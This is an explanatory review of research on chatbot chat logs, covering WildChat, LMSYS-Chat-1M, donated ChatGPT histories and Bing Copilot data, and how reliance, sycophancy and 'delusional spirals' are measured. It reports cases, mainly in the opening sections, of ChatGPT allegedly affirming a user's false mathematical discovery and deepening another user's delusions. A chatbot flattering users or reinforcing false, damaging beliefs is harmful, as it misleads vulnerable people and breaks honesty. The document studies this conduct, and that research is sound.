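# What Large Chat Log Datasets Reveal About Long Conversations with AI Chatbots

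## What a chat log records and how conversations are measured

A chat log is the stored text of a conversation between a person and an AI chatbot. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), programs that write replies using patterns learned from very large amounts of text. The services save conversations so that users can return to them. Researchers now work with millions of these logs, some from open datasets and some donated by users. Many more remain within the companies that run the chatbots.

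One reason to study chat logs is that people have reportedly come to believe false things over weeks of chatting. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), Allan Brooks, a Canadian father of three, spent three weeks in the spring of 2025 convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory, and he is now suing OpenAI. Nolan (2025), writing in Fortune, put Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT at more than a million words and 300 hours. *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (CBS News, 2026) described a 54-year-old woman who went to a beach for a sunset date with a fellow writer who never came. Memories of such weeks fade, and a legal complaint presents only one side. The log is the only direct record of what the user and the chatbot wrote. The question is how much anyone can learn from it about how long people talk, who comes back, who starts to lean on a chatbot for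 comfort, and whether anything measurable in the text comes before a chatbot strengthens a false and harmful belief.

ChatGPT users can ask for a copy of their data. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected these files from 300 people for *Bowling with ChatGPT* and found that they contain the messages, an identifier for each message and each conversation, the time of creation, the model that replied and the type of content. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which analyses 80 of the same people, also lists the status of each response. Because each file covers one account, researchers can put a person's conversations in order. Open datasets identify users less reliably, by a hashed IP address, which is a scrambled form of a network address.

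Even the text of a conversation takes some reconstruction. ChatGPT exports each conversation as a branching tree, because editing an earlier message or asking for a fresh reply opens a new branch. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 people who reported psychological harm. They kept one branch per conversation and dropped hidden system messages, although these can influence the visible replies. Some participants sent PDF files, which contain no message times. Researchers may receive voice conversations only as transcripts, without the tone of voice.

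A chat log has no entry for the user's state of mind, a diagnosis, a bereavement, a lost job, or the hours spent on another company's chatbot, and these gaps matter more than what it records. A lawsuit described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* alleges that ChatGPT drove a man with bipolar disorder deeper into delusions he already had. Checking whether his delusions deepened would require knowing how he was before the first message. The text also doesn't always show whether users mean what they write. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character, and there may be no single message that marks the change.

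### Messages, turns, conversations and histories

A message is one text from either the user or the chatbot. A turn is one user message together with the chatbot's reply. A conversation is one thread of turns, and a history is all of one user's conversations in order of time. Studies count different units. Karnam and colleagues count turns and report an average of 6.0 per conversation, while Moore and colleagues count messages and report a median of 14, or about 7 turns. In the exports described in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), messages may also come from a software tool, so counting every message can include texts that neither the user nor the chatbot wrote.

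The two figures are similar, but one is a mean and the other is a median. A few very long conversations can raise a mean but barely change a median. One participant in the 19-person study had 527 conversations, with a median length of 6 messages and a maximum of 1,542. Someone who read one of those conversations at random would probably conclude that this person used the chatbot for quick questions.

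"Long" can also refer to the number of turns, the hours a conversation lasts or the months over which a user keeps returning. Karnam and colleagues compared their 300 donors with 300 heavy users of WildChat, an open dataset. The donors had about 1.1 times as many conversations each, 2.3 times as many turns per conversation and 2.1 times as long a period of activity (714 days against 333). However, their average conversation lasted 16.6 hours, about 40 times as long as the 0.4 hours in WildChat. Typing six turns doesn't take 16.6 hours, so the figure must be the total time between the first message and the last, including nights. It therefore mostly reflects people going back to old threads.

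Other researchers try to estimate the time users actually spend. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used a rule for this in a trial. If the next message comes within a minute, the gap counts as the duration of the current message; otherwise the message counts as 15 seconds. Suppose a user asks one question each morning for ten days in the same thread, and each reply takes ten seconds. The conversation is 10 turns long and spans nine days, but under the rule it lasts about four minutes. The team checked the rule against voice conversations, where the true length is known, and found that it tends to underestimate. The error may be larger for text, because a message that takes five minutes to compose counts as 15 seconds. The 300 hours in the Brooks case call for the same caution. They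 average about 14 hours a day over three weeks, so it matters a lot whether they include pauses.

### Reliance, sycophancy, reinforcement and spirals

Emotional reliance is dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company. Researchers measure it by questionnaire or infer it from affective cues, which are signs of emotional engagement in the text, such as affection, a request for support or a pet name. These cues may not reflect how much a user relies on the chatbot. One classifier that Phang and colleagues built detects affectionate or appreciative language, including thanking the chatbot for being there, so it may often flag users who are just being polite. It could also miss a lonely user who depends on a nightly chat about football that contains no emotional words.

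Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user at the expense of accuracy. Loss of accuracy is hard to check at scale, and some studies leave it out of their definition. Moore and colleagues count any message that restates the user's point to signal understanding as sycophantic, although good listeners do this too. They will therefore count more messages as sycophantic than a study that requires an error.

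Belief reinforcement occurs when a chatbot's replies strengthen a user's belief, and it is harmful when the belief is false and damaging. Establishing it would require knowing how strong the belief was before and after the replies, and having evidence that the replies caused the change. In a log, the only evidence of the user's belief is what the user wrote at each point. Researchers use the term "delusional spiral" when a user and chatbot elaborate a false belief together over a series of conversations. In psychiatry, a delusion is a fixed belief that does not change in response to contrary evidence. Labels in this research use a different test. A message is labeled "delusion endorsement" if it affirms something impossible or highly implausible as true, and the label is not a diagnosis of anyone. For a similar reason, Moore and colleagues use "AI delusions" rather than "AI psychosis", since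 a delusion is a symptom and psychosis is a broader clinical condition.

### How researchers label millions of messages

Moore and colleagues used an LLM annotator, a language model instructed to label text, to check 391,562 messages for 28 features, called codes, because there were too many messages to label by hand. For each code, the model received a definition with examples, the message and the three messages before it, and returned a score from 0 to 10. A message counted as a match if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for codes about harm and a few others.

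Phang and colleagues ran roughly 36 million such classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. In a typical one, the model checks whether the chatbot's message contains a pet name like "honey" or "sweetie" and outputs yes, no or unsure. To save computation, five broad classifiers, for signs such as loneliness and vulnerability, screened each conversation first. Narrower classifiers ran only if a related broad one flagged the conversation, so a cue counts as absent if it appears in a conversation that the broad classifier did not flag.

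Researchers usually check an LLM's labels by having people label a sample and comparing the results. Moore and colleagues drew 280 messages at random, ten for each code, and three raters judged each one. A majority of the raters found the relevant feature in 25 messages. The LLM flagged 49, including 19 of those 25.

Precision is the share of flagged messages that have the feature, which was 19 of 49, or 39%. Recall is the share of real cases that the annotator catches, which was 19 of 25, or 76%. In this sample, the annotator flagged almost twice as many messages as the human majority did but still missed about a quarter of the real cases.

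Plain accuracy hides this. The LLM and the human majority gave the same answer on 244 of the 280 messages, which is 87%. But a useless annotator that answered "no" every time would have scored 91%, because most messages lack any given feature. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The LLM answered "yes" on 17.5% of the messages and the human majority on 8.9%. If they had answered independently at those rates, they would have agreed on about 76.7% of messages. They actually agreed on 87.1%, so kappa is (0.871 − 0.767) / (1 − 0.767), or 0.45. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for an annotator that always answers "no".

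The headline figure from the same study is higher, at 0.57 over 560 messages. But the LLM had already flagged half of those messages, which inflates recall (96% overall, against 76% in the random half). The human raters reached a kappa of only 0.61 among themselves, so part of the difficulty lies in the definitions. Agreement between the LLM and humans also varied widely by code. It was 0.90 for romantic interest on the chatbot's side, but 0.03 for platonic affinity, which is hardly better than chance. Each code had only 20 test messages. For two codes, the chatbot dismissing counterevidence and the chatbot claiming that others admire the user, the human majority found no positive examples, so it is unknown how well the LLM detects either.

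Karnam and colleagues checked their annotator, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 50 conversations. It matched the human labels 76.8% of the time on average, while the human annotators reached an average kappa of 0.84. The team concludes that the task was almost as hard for people as for the model. That seems too favorable to the model, because kappa is never higher than raw agreement, so the humans must have agreed on more than 84% of the items. Phang and colleagues validated their classifiers on a small set of internal examples, and they treat the results as descriptive statistics about many users, not as reliable labels for individual conversations.

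### Why long conversations collect false labels

Errors of this kind would do limited damage if they fell evenly on all conversations. Under a common counting rule they do not. Suppose an annotator wrongly flags 1% of messages, and a conversation counts as flagged when any message in it is. If the errors are independent, the chance that a conversation of *n* messages with no real cue escapes a false flag is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one false flag is

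1 − 0.99ⁿ

If an annotator wrongly flags 1% of messages, errors are independent, and one flagged message is enough to count a conversation as emotionally engaged, a study would wrongly count about 13% of 14-message conversations and 63% of 100-message conversations. It would find nearly five times as much emotional engagement among users with the longer conversations, even if no user in either group ever showed affection for a chatbot. Real errors tend to cluster, for instance when an annotator mistakes a whole role-play for sincere talk, and clustering makes the rise less steep. But a 1% error rate is optimistic. In the random sample from Moore and colleagues, the LLM wrongly flagged 12% of the messages without the feature, averaged over all codes.

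Even a perfect annotator would not entirely remove the problem, because a longer conversation also gives real cues more chances to occur. The share of conversations with at least one cue therefore partly measures length, regardless of what the user feels.

Phang and colleagues acknowledge the bias in a footnote and work out a correction in an appendix. Take a conversation with *N* labelled messages, of which *m* are flagged, and choose a standard length *K*. The corrected score is the chance that *K* messages drawn at random from the conversation include at least one flagged message:

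1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Conversations shorter than *K* keep the simple score of 1 or 0. If *K* is 14, for example, a conversation with one flagged message out of 100 scores 0.14 instead of 1. The two groups in the example would then both average about 13%, and the false difference between them would disappear.

When the team applied this correction to their trial, the pattern across light and heavy users stayed much the same, but the heaviest users scored relatively lower than before, as expected if they have longer conversations. So the bias exaggerated the heaviest users' scores but did not create the pattern. The paper's main results use the uncorrected score. For the 3 million conversations from the live service, the annotator judged each whole conversation in one query, so the multiplication above does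 not apply in that form. A longer text may also give an annotator more to misread, but this is less clear.

User-level statistics have the same problem. The share of users with at least five flagged messages, for example, rises as users' histories get longer, and some histories run to more than 100,000 messages. Rates per message avoid this. By contrast, the analysis by Karnam and colleagues underrepresents the longest conversations, because it leaves out those that exceeded GPT-4o's input limit.

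### What each kind of evidence can observe

Better labels would still not show what causes changes in conversations. Phang and colleagues found a small set of users whose conversations contained more affective cues as the weeks passed, but could not tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in the users' lives caused the increase. An experiment that randomly assigns people to different chatbots can separate the two, but it is short and people's use of the chatbot is somewhat artificial.

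| Kind of evidence | Single conversation | Whole history | Outcome for the user | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open dataset | Yes, full text | In part, through a hashed IP address | No | No |
| Donated logs | Yes, full text | Yes for one service, if the export is complete | Only with a questionnaire or interview | No |
| Company's privacy-preserving analysis | Labels and summaries only | Yes, within its own service | Only with a linked survey | Not from observation alone |
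| Randomised experiment | Yes, with consent | Only for the period of the trial | Yes, mostly self-reported | Yes, for whatever the researchers assign at random |

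## The open datasets WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Researchers who have neither data donors nor a company's permission can use two open datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Collection for both began in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT launched. In both cases, researchers gave people free access to chatbots in return for permission to publish their conversations.

In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released one million conversations from a website that they ran until August 2023. Visitors could chat with a single model, with two models of their choice side by side, or with two anonymous models that the site picked at random. The random mode was part of Chatbot Arena, a platform for comparing models, and the team attracted visitors by regularly publishing a leaderboard. The site offered 25 models, but 49% of the conversations are with the open model Vicuna-13B and fewer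 than 1% are with GPT-4.

Visitors needed no account and consented by accepting the terms of use. The team tried to remove conversations containing personal information and left the rest unchanged, including unsafe exchanges. OpenAI's moderation tool, an automatic filter for harmful content, flagged 54,427 conversations, 863 of them for self-harm. The true numbers are probably higher, because the team found many harmful conversations the tool had missed.

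The site received visitors from 210,479 IP addresses, with an average of about 4.8 conversations each. Each released conversation includes only an ID, the model's name, the text, the language and the moderation result. Without a user identifier or a date, nobody can connect two visits by the same person. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models, so someone who typed "I feel lonely" may have wanted company or may have been testing which of two models gave the better answer.

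WildChat is more useful for studying people over time. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host AI demonstrations. One ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, both through OpenAI's API, which lets programs send requests to a model. Users needed no account here either. They accepted an agreement on the collection, use and sharing of their data, then had to confirm a pop-up that said, "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls the pop-up the clearest part of the process.

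WildChat's server stored individual turns, so the team had to rebuild the conversations. They matched turns by IP address, request headers (which describe the user's browser) and the earlier conversation text included in each request. They relaxed the IP address requirement where necessary because some addresses changed during a conversation. From 2.7 million turns they rebuilt 1,054,528 conversations, kept 14,743 for a benchmark and released the rest. Software removed names, phone numbers and similar details in ten languages. The published files include the time, country, state, request headers and a hashed IP address.

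The team suspended GPT-4 from July to October 2023 for budgetary reasons, so a user who stopped appearing in the logs that July may have left only because the model was unavailable.

A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends the collection to July 2025. The first release carried the Allen Institute for AI's own ImpACT licence, and the later one carries ODC-By, an open licence that requires attribution. Researchers use different versions of the newer dataset. Karnam and colleagues count 4,743,336 conversations from 2,641,054 hashed IP addresses. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists 3,199,860 conversations for WildChat, about a third fewer, from 1,833,730 addresses. Percentages from the two versions may therefore differ even when both analyses are correct.

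| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | First WildChat | WildChat-4.8M (larger count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to April 2024 | March 2023 to July 2025 |
| Models | 25, mostly Vicuna | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | GPT models |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 | 4,743,336 |
| IP addresses | 210,479 | 204,736 | 2,641,054 |
| Conversations per address | 4.8 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Mean turns per conversation | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
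| User identifier in the release | None | Hashed IP address | Hashed IP address |

### How long the conversations last

Most conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are one question and one answer. Yan and colleagues give a median of 1 turn for both datasets. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) gives a median of 2, but only because it counts each message as a turn. By its count, single exchanges make up over 60% of WildChat and 67% of LMSYS-Chat-1M.

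In the first WildChat, Zhao and colleagues found that about 41% of conversations had more than one turn and 3.7% went beyond ten. The distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that most conversations are short but a few are so long that they account for much of the total number of turns. The mean was 2.54 turns, so conversations with more than one turn averaged almost 5. Since a conversation beyond ten turns has at least eleven, the longest 3.7% of conversations contain at least 16% of all turns. A researcher who picks conversations at random will mostly read quick questions, but picking turns at random makes landing in one of these long conversations at least four times as likely.

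The short lengths reflect the websites as much as the people using them. The 300 ChatGPT users who donated their histories averaged 6.0 turns per conversation. Yan and colleagues gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five commercial chatbots had shared through public links, and found a mean of 4.62 turns and a median of 2. People probably share their more interesting conversations, so these may be longer than ordinary ones. WildChat users had no accounts, so they presumably had no list of old conversations to return to. Someone who came back to the same problem the next day would have started a new conversation, whereas in ChatGPT they might have continued the old one.

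### Who comes back

Few WildChat users appear to return. Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of the hashed IP addresses in WildChat-4.8M have only one conversation, and about 99% have fewer than ten. Only 837 of the 2.6 million addresses have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

These figures track IP addresses rather than people, so they can understate or overstate how often people return. Internet providers change addresses, and people move between home, office and phone, so one person can appear as several users. A woman who wrote to the chatbot every evening for a month could appear as a dozen users with two or three conversations each. A family, university or company may also share one address, which can make several people's conversations about tax law, a school essay and a break-up look like those of one frequent user.

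The size of the second problem follows from the numbers that Karnam and colleagues report. The mean is 1.8 conversations per address, with a standard deviation of 247.9. For any set of counts, the largest must be at least

(standard deviation² + mean²) / mean

which here is about 34,000. So at least one address has 34,000 conversations or more. Spread over the whole period, that is 39 new conversations a day for 29 months, which suggests a program or a large shared network. The same expression gives the average from the conversation's side: pick a conversation at random, and on average it comes from an address with about 34,000 of them.

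Researchers can filter out shared addresses, such as those of offices, but they may also lose individuals who use the chatbot heavily. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) started from the smaller version of WildChat-4.8M and dropped every address that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, or with more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses (0.2% of the total) and 677,000 conversations (21%). The rule is sensible for their purpose, but it would be a problem for a study of reliance. A lonely person who opened the chatbot every night for six months would have more than 161 conversations and would be excluded.

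Programs distort the figures further. Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation "templated" if it shared its first 500 characters with at least 99 others. They found 774 templates, which make up 39% of the dataset. These include instructions to format lists of ingredients, judge whether a text is a job advertisement and translate recipes from English to French. People don't type such things thousands of times, so somebody was evidently using the free chatbot as an API. Even without the templates, the daily numbers of conversations and addresses remain abnormally high after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson used only the data from before that month.

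The most common template appears in 200,698 conversations, or 6% of the dataset. It instructs the model to play an AI named Zexy in a group on the gaming platform Blockman Go, to be conversational and to add emoji for playfulness. This matters especially for anyone looking for affection in the logs, because an LLM annotator that looks for warmth in the chatbot's messages could flag many of these conversations, even though whoever wrote the template asked for that warmth.

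This traffic also casts doubt on the 95% figure. Between the first release and WildChat-4.8M, the number of conversations grew less than fivefold while the number of addresses grew thirteenfold. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the share of conversations from returning addresses dropped sharply after September 2024, as the API-like use rose. A program that sends its requests from many addresses would produce this pattern, so many of the 2.5 million one-time "users" may be addresses used by programs rather than people.

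### The comparison with Bing Copilot

To study how individuals change, researchers need better identifiers and a more ordinary group of users. Hicke, of Cornell University, and Tomlinson, of Microsoft Research, had both in the logs of Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft recognises the chatbot's users by account logins and cookies, small files that a website stores in the browser. The logs cover conversations in the English-language interface from January to September 2024.

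The logs did not mark anyone's first conversation, so Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everyone who had used the chatbot between January and March and treated those who first appeared from April onwards as new. They drew two samples from these new users. To track overall changes in use, they took about 1,000 conversations from each day, 175,061 in all. To follow individuals, they grouped people by their number of active days, from 1 to 49, with a final group for 50 or more. They picked about 250 people from each group and took every conversation these people had until the end of September, for a total of 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. A simple random sample would have contained very few frequent users, because most people were active on only a few days.

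They measured how many messages users sent and how long their sentences were, and had GPT-4o-mini label each conversation by purpose, subject and whether the user's task was completed. The completion label is weak. In a test on 300 WildChat conversations, the two authors agreed with each other on only 62% (κ = 0.25), and the model's agreement with either of them was no higher. They noticed that the model often marked a conversation as incomplete when the user had no task and had only written "Hi". They therefore treat the label as a rough sign of how concrete the request was.

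Over the six months, the average number of user messages in a Copilot conversation and the complexity of the sentences both rose about 1.5-fold. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while requests to write or edit a text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. These changes may mean that people were learning to use the chatbot for more tasks.

Individual users changed very little over time. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each user's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. Sentences became 6 to 10% more complex, and completion rose by 0 to 2%. Among users with 11 to 25 active days, the number of messages per conversation fell. The averages had changed because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. If 100 people send two messages per conversation in April, and 100 newcomers who send four join them in September, the average rises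 from two to three even though nobody has changed their behavior.

The same problem affects attempts to measure growing attachment. If the share of intimate conversations on a service rises from month to month, existing users may be growing closer to the chatbot, or more people who already wanted closeness may be joining. Only records that follow individual users over time can distinguish between these explanations.

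People who went on to use Copilot on 26 days or more wrote longer messages and brought more professional and creative work in their first conversations than lighter users did. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within a user's own history. Copilot users narrowed their range over time, with 10 to 30% fewer kinds of purpose and subject in the last quarter than in the first. WildChat users with few or moderate active days broadened their range, while the heaviest users showed no significant change. It isn't clear how much of this difference comes from the users and how much from identifying WildChat users by hashed addresses.

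Hicke and Tomlinson describe user habits as "sticky", and their evidence is good for the average user on the measures they used, but weaker for unusual users. An average over hundreds of people can stay flat while one person goes from asking about recipes to discussing a secret mission, or while equal numbers of people change in opposite directions, as they point out. They did not measure affection, dependence or belief.

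The comparison does show how unusual WildChat is. Among users with ten or fewer active days, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, programming 14.5% and 5.1%, and travel 0.6% and 3.2%. Hicke and Tomlinson also measured how much the distributions of subjects differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It was 0.28 between WildChat and Copilot's light users, and 0.19 between WildChat and Copilot's heavy users. WildChat is thus closer to the heavy users, whom Hicke and Tomlinson call power users, and they suspect that the Hugging Face site attracted such people. The Allen Institute for AI, which hosts WildChat, likewise expects that most of its users were developers or had some connection to the IT sector.

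Part of the gap may come from Copilot, though. Because it was inside a search engine, it received search queries, and some people used it just to get to a website. The comparison shows that the two groups differ, but determining which is closer to the people who now use ChatGPT every day would require data from a third group.

### Habits that form in the first few conversations

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examines when users form habits, which matters if those habits are hard to change. It uses 139,535 conversations in the first WildChat release, from 7,955 addresses with more than three conversations each. Most of the analysis covers the 2,032 addresses that had at least ten conversations over at least 15 days.

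The researchers took only the user's opening message from each conversation and split it into what the user wanted and how the user asked. In "Please write a Python program", the program is the request and "please" is part of the expression. A language model turned each part into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers, and the researchers measured the distance between a user's new message and the earlier ones. A part counted as a new type if it was far enough from all earlier ones.

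Requests kept branching out, while the ways of asking soon stopped. For a user's *i*-th conversation, the team fitted these curves:

types of request ≈ 0.645 × *i* + 0.898

types of expression ≈ 1.004 × log(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450

After 20 conversations, the average user had made about 14 kinds of request in three or four kinds of wording. Most of the variety in wording had appeared within the first three to five conversations. When the team shuffled each user's conversations into random order, the convergence largely disappeared, so it reflects the order in which the conversations took place. Each user settled into their own style rather than a common one.

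Users who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of their later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as priming, in which users' first attempts shape what follows. A simpler explanation is that some people habitually write "please". The team tried to rule this out with a regression that gives each user a personal baseline. But early use of "please" has only one value per user, so the regression can separate its effect from that of a lifelong habit only by assuming that the two are unrelated, which they surely are not. Although the quick settling is well supported, the influence of the first conversations on later ones is not.

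The same caution applies to their finding that users with more varied early wording remained active for longer. Each increase of 0.01 in the average distance between a user's first messages was associated with remaining active for about 5 to 6% more days. People who arrive with many different needs would both phrase things in more ways and have more reasons to return.

Two smaller results bear more directly on reliance. When users asked for social or emotional support, their wording differed from their usual style more than it did for any other kind of task, and almost twice as much as in a random selection of their conversations. This difference could help researchers find such conversations. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording became varied again. A change in someone's language may therefore follow a change of model, so researchers looking for signs of trouble would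 need to know which model replied.

The analysis covers only the opening message of each conversation, so it cannot show what happens afterward. A user might start every evening with the same short greeting but end up discussing a different topic each time.

### Personal disclosure and small talk

WildChat users shared a lot about themselves, even though they had agreed to have their conversations published. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,000 English conversations from the first release, one per hashed IP address. A commercial detector found personally identifiable information, such as names and email addresses, in over 70% of the queries, although WildChat's makers had already run software to remove it. Releasing such data openly therefore carries a privacy risk.

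The detector behind the 70% figure counts any name of an organisation or person, without distinguishing real people from fictional characters, so the figure does not measure the share of users who confided in the chatbot. Names were especially common in requests for fiction. GPT-4's labels for sensitive topics are a closer measure of disclosure. By the team's summary, almost 15% of queries mentioned a sensitive topic outside the usual categories of identifying information. One user wrote of being lonely while their parents were divorcing, and another asked whether they were wrong to stop texting a girlfriend. Relationships and emotional health were not among the most frequent topics. Both fall between healthcare (4.1% of conversations) and politics and religion (0.7%) in a list that appears to run from common to rare.

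Small talk is hard to count. Mireshghallah and colleagues tried to label general chitchat but gave up because fewer than 70% of the labels they checked by hand were right. Their sample also left out conversations in which the user typed fewer than 20 characters in total, including many that were just "hello". Hicke and Tomlinson reported that small talk made up 2.4% of light users' conversations in both WildChat and Copilot. But they told their annotator to choose that label only if the conversation fitted no other subject, so an hour of casual chat about a television series would count as entertainment.

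In these datasets too, a few people can shape the totals. When Mireshghallah and colleagues took one conversation per IP address, explanations were the most common task. When they sampled from all conversations without that limit, story writing came first, because some users asked for stories repeatedly. Both rankings are valid, but only the first gives each user equal weight.

### Whether the open logs can show reliance or a change of belief

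WildChat is useful for studying what happens within a single conversation. In the first release alone, some 38,000 conversations (3.7%) run past ten turns, and researchers have the full text of both sides. They can test whether the chatbot agrees more readily at turn 20 than at turn 2, or whether it still corrects a false claim after the user has repeated it. The results would apply to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as they were in 2023 and 2024, and later models may behave differently.

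It is hard to tell from WildChat what users believe, because someone who claims to have solved physics may be drafting a novel, and researchers can't ask users what they meant. Zhao and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on the opening messages of a sample of English conversations, and it labeled 61.9% of them as assisted or creative writing.

Users also knew that others might read their messages. Karnam and colleagues warn of an observer effect, in which people behave differently when they know someone is recording them, and a person in distress may well have kept quiet or gone elsewhere. But the Allen Institute for AI points out that an anonymous service may also draw out things people would avoid saying where they have to register. Zhao and colleagues found a great deal of sexual content, which supports this. WildChat may therefore contain too few or too many intimate and desperate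 conversations, so their frequency there is not a reliable base rate for chatbot users in general.

Emotional reliance is even harder to establish, because it develops over weeks and the open logs do not reliably link one person's conversations over that time. In WildChat, a researcher could pick one of the 837 busy addresses, read hundreds of conversations in order and see more and more requests for comfort. But the researcher would have no questionnaire to show whether the person felt worse without the chatbot, and could not be certain that it was one person. If the address then stopped appearing, the log would not show whether its user had recovered, moved to ChatGPT's own site, changed internet provider or gone into hospital.

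## Complete histories donated by users

Users can easily link their own conversations, because their account holds them all in order. In a data donation, users download a copy of their account data, upload it to the researchers' website and usually fill in a questionnaire, in return for payment. In the European Union, companies must supply the copy. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* explains that Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to the personal data that a company processes about them. ChatGPT's export function also works in other countries, so researchers can collect histories there too.

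Most donors wrote their messages before they had heard of the study, whereas WildChat's users agreed to publication before typing anything. But donors know what is in their histories when they decide whether to share them, so embarrassment can keep people out of the sample even though it didn't change what they wrote.

### InVivoGPT

Karnam and colleagues call their collection of 300 ChatGPT histories InVivoGPT. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and gathered the histories between July 2025 and January 2026. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They received $2 for a survey, $5 for their conversations and up to $5 more for optional material such as uploaded images. The team did not collect the file with each user's name, phone number and email address.

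Half of the participants lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. About 61% were men, and 30% paid for ChatGPT. They donated 138,231 conversations with 825,672 turns, going back to December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's launch. The average participant had 461 conversations over 714 days.

GPT-4o labelled the topic of each conversation, the personal data that users disclosed and several features of how the two sides wrote to each other. For each turn, it also classified whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an assistant that carries out instructions, an advisor that offers expertise or a companion. In the team's test on 262 turns, its accuracy was lowest for topics (70%) and for these roles (72%), and highest for human-like language (82 to 83%). The 28% error rate for roles is a concern because it is about twice the share of all turns labelled "companion"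 (14.2%).

### The average conversation and the average minute of use

Conversations in InVivoGPT have a mean length of 6.0 turns and a standard deviation of 17.8. No conversation can be shorter than one turn, so such a wide spread must come from some very long ones. To see how much of people's use these take up, imagine picking a turn at random instead of a conversation. A conversation with 60 turns is then 60 times as likely to come up as a conversation with one. If *L* is the length of a conversation, the expected length of the one that contains the chosen turn is

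mean of *L*² / mean of *L* = mean + variance / mean

For InVivoGPT, this gives 6.0 + 17.8²/6.0, or about 59 turns. For WildChat-4.8M, which has a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 3.2, it gives about 8 turns.

A small example shows why the two averages differ so much. Suppose someone has nine conversations of one turn each and one of 51 turns. The mean is 6 turns, but 51 of the 60 turns, or 85%, belong to the long conversation. If every turn takes about the same time, the person also spends 85% of their time with the chatbot in that conversation.

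Counting conversations is a good way to learn what people usually open a chatbot for, but counting turns or minutes is better for studying what they are exposed to. For example, if 2% of conversations were about companionship and these ran ten times as long as the others, they would take up 17% of all turns. Most conversations can therefore be short and practical even if people spend much of their time in long, personal ones.

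The figure of 59 is sensitive to extreme cases. A single conversation of 2,000 turns would add almost 5 to it. The gap between 59 and 8 also reflects who is in each dataset. The same formula gives about 17 for the 300 busy WildChat addresses that Karnam and colleagues used for comparison.

### Companionship, human-like language and suggestions

Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about 40% of participants used ChatGPT as a companion in a given month. By mid-2025, nearly 70% did. Companion conversations were at first shorter than other conversations, but by mid-2025 they were about as long. Role-play made up 43% of companion use and mental health 24%. People treated the chatbot as a companion more often when they spoke to it, in 35% of turns with audio compared with 14% of other turns.

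The rise from 40% to 70% may overstate the change. A participant counted as a companion user in any month with at least one turn labelled as companion use, so mislabelling becomes more likely to affect the result as people send more turns, just as it does in longer conversations. If 1% of turns were wrongly labelled, someone who never used ChatGPT as a companion would have a 40% chance of being counted in a month with 50 turns and a 70% chance in a month with 120. Participants averaged about 117 turns a month over their whole histories, so heavier use alone could produce the same rise.

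The share of each participant's turns that involved companionship is better evidence, because it doesn't automatically rise with use. For the average participant, this share rose from 5.7% in May 2024 to 9.1% by mid-2025. This suggests real growth, although companionship remained a small part of what most people did. The share across all turns in the dataset was higher, at 14.2%, probably because some of the heaviest users accounted for a disproportionate number of the companion turns.

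ChatGPT's language changed more than its users' did. Karnam and colleagues counted messages in which it presented itself in human terms, such as by saying it was glad or sorry. These rose from about 30% of its messages to about 60%, mostly after mid-2024, while the equivalent share for users stayed between 20% and 30%. The criterion was broad, and two thirds of the flagged messages used "I" or similar words. Because users barely changed, the most likely cause is the new models. The change may also have affected the companion result. The annotator labeled the user's role for ChatGPT from the whole conversation, so warmer replies may have led it to find more companionship even when users wrote just as before.

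Users also began to follow the chatbot's suggestions more often. A turn counts as followed if, for example, ChatGPT ends a packing list by asking whether the trip includes hiking and the user answers. Before GPT-4o, about 11% of conversations contained at least one such turn, and afterwards almost 50% did. Over the whole period, the share was highest in companion conversations (42%) and lowest when users treated ChatGPT as an advisor (25%).

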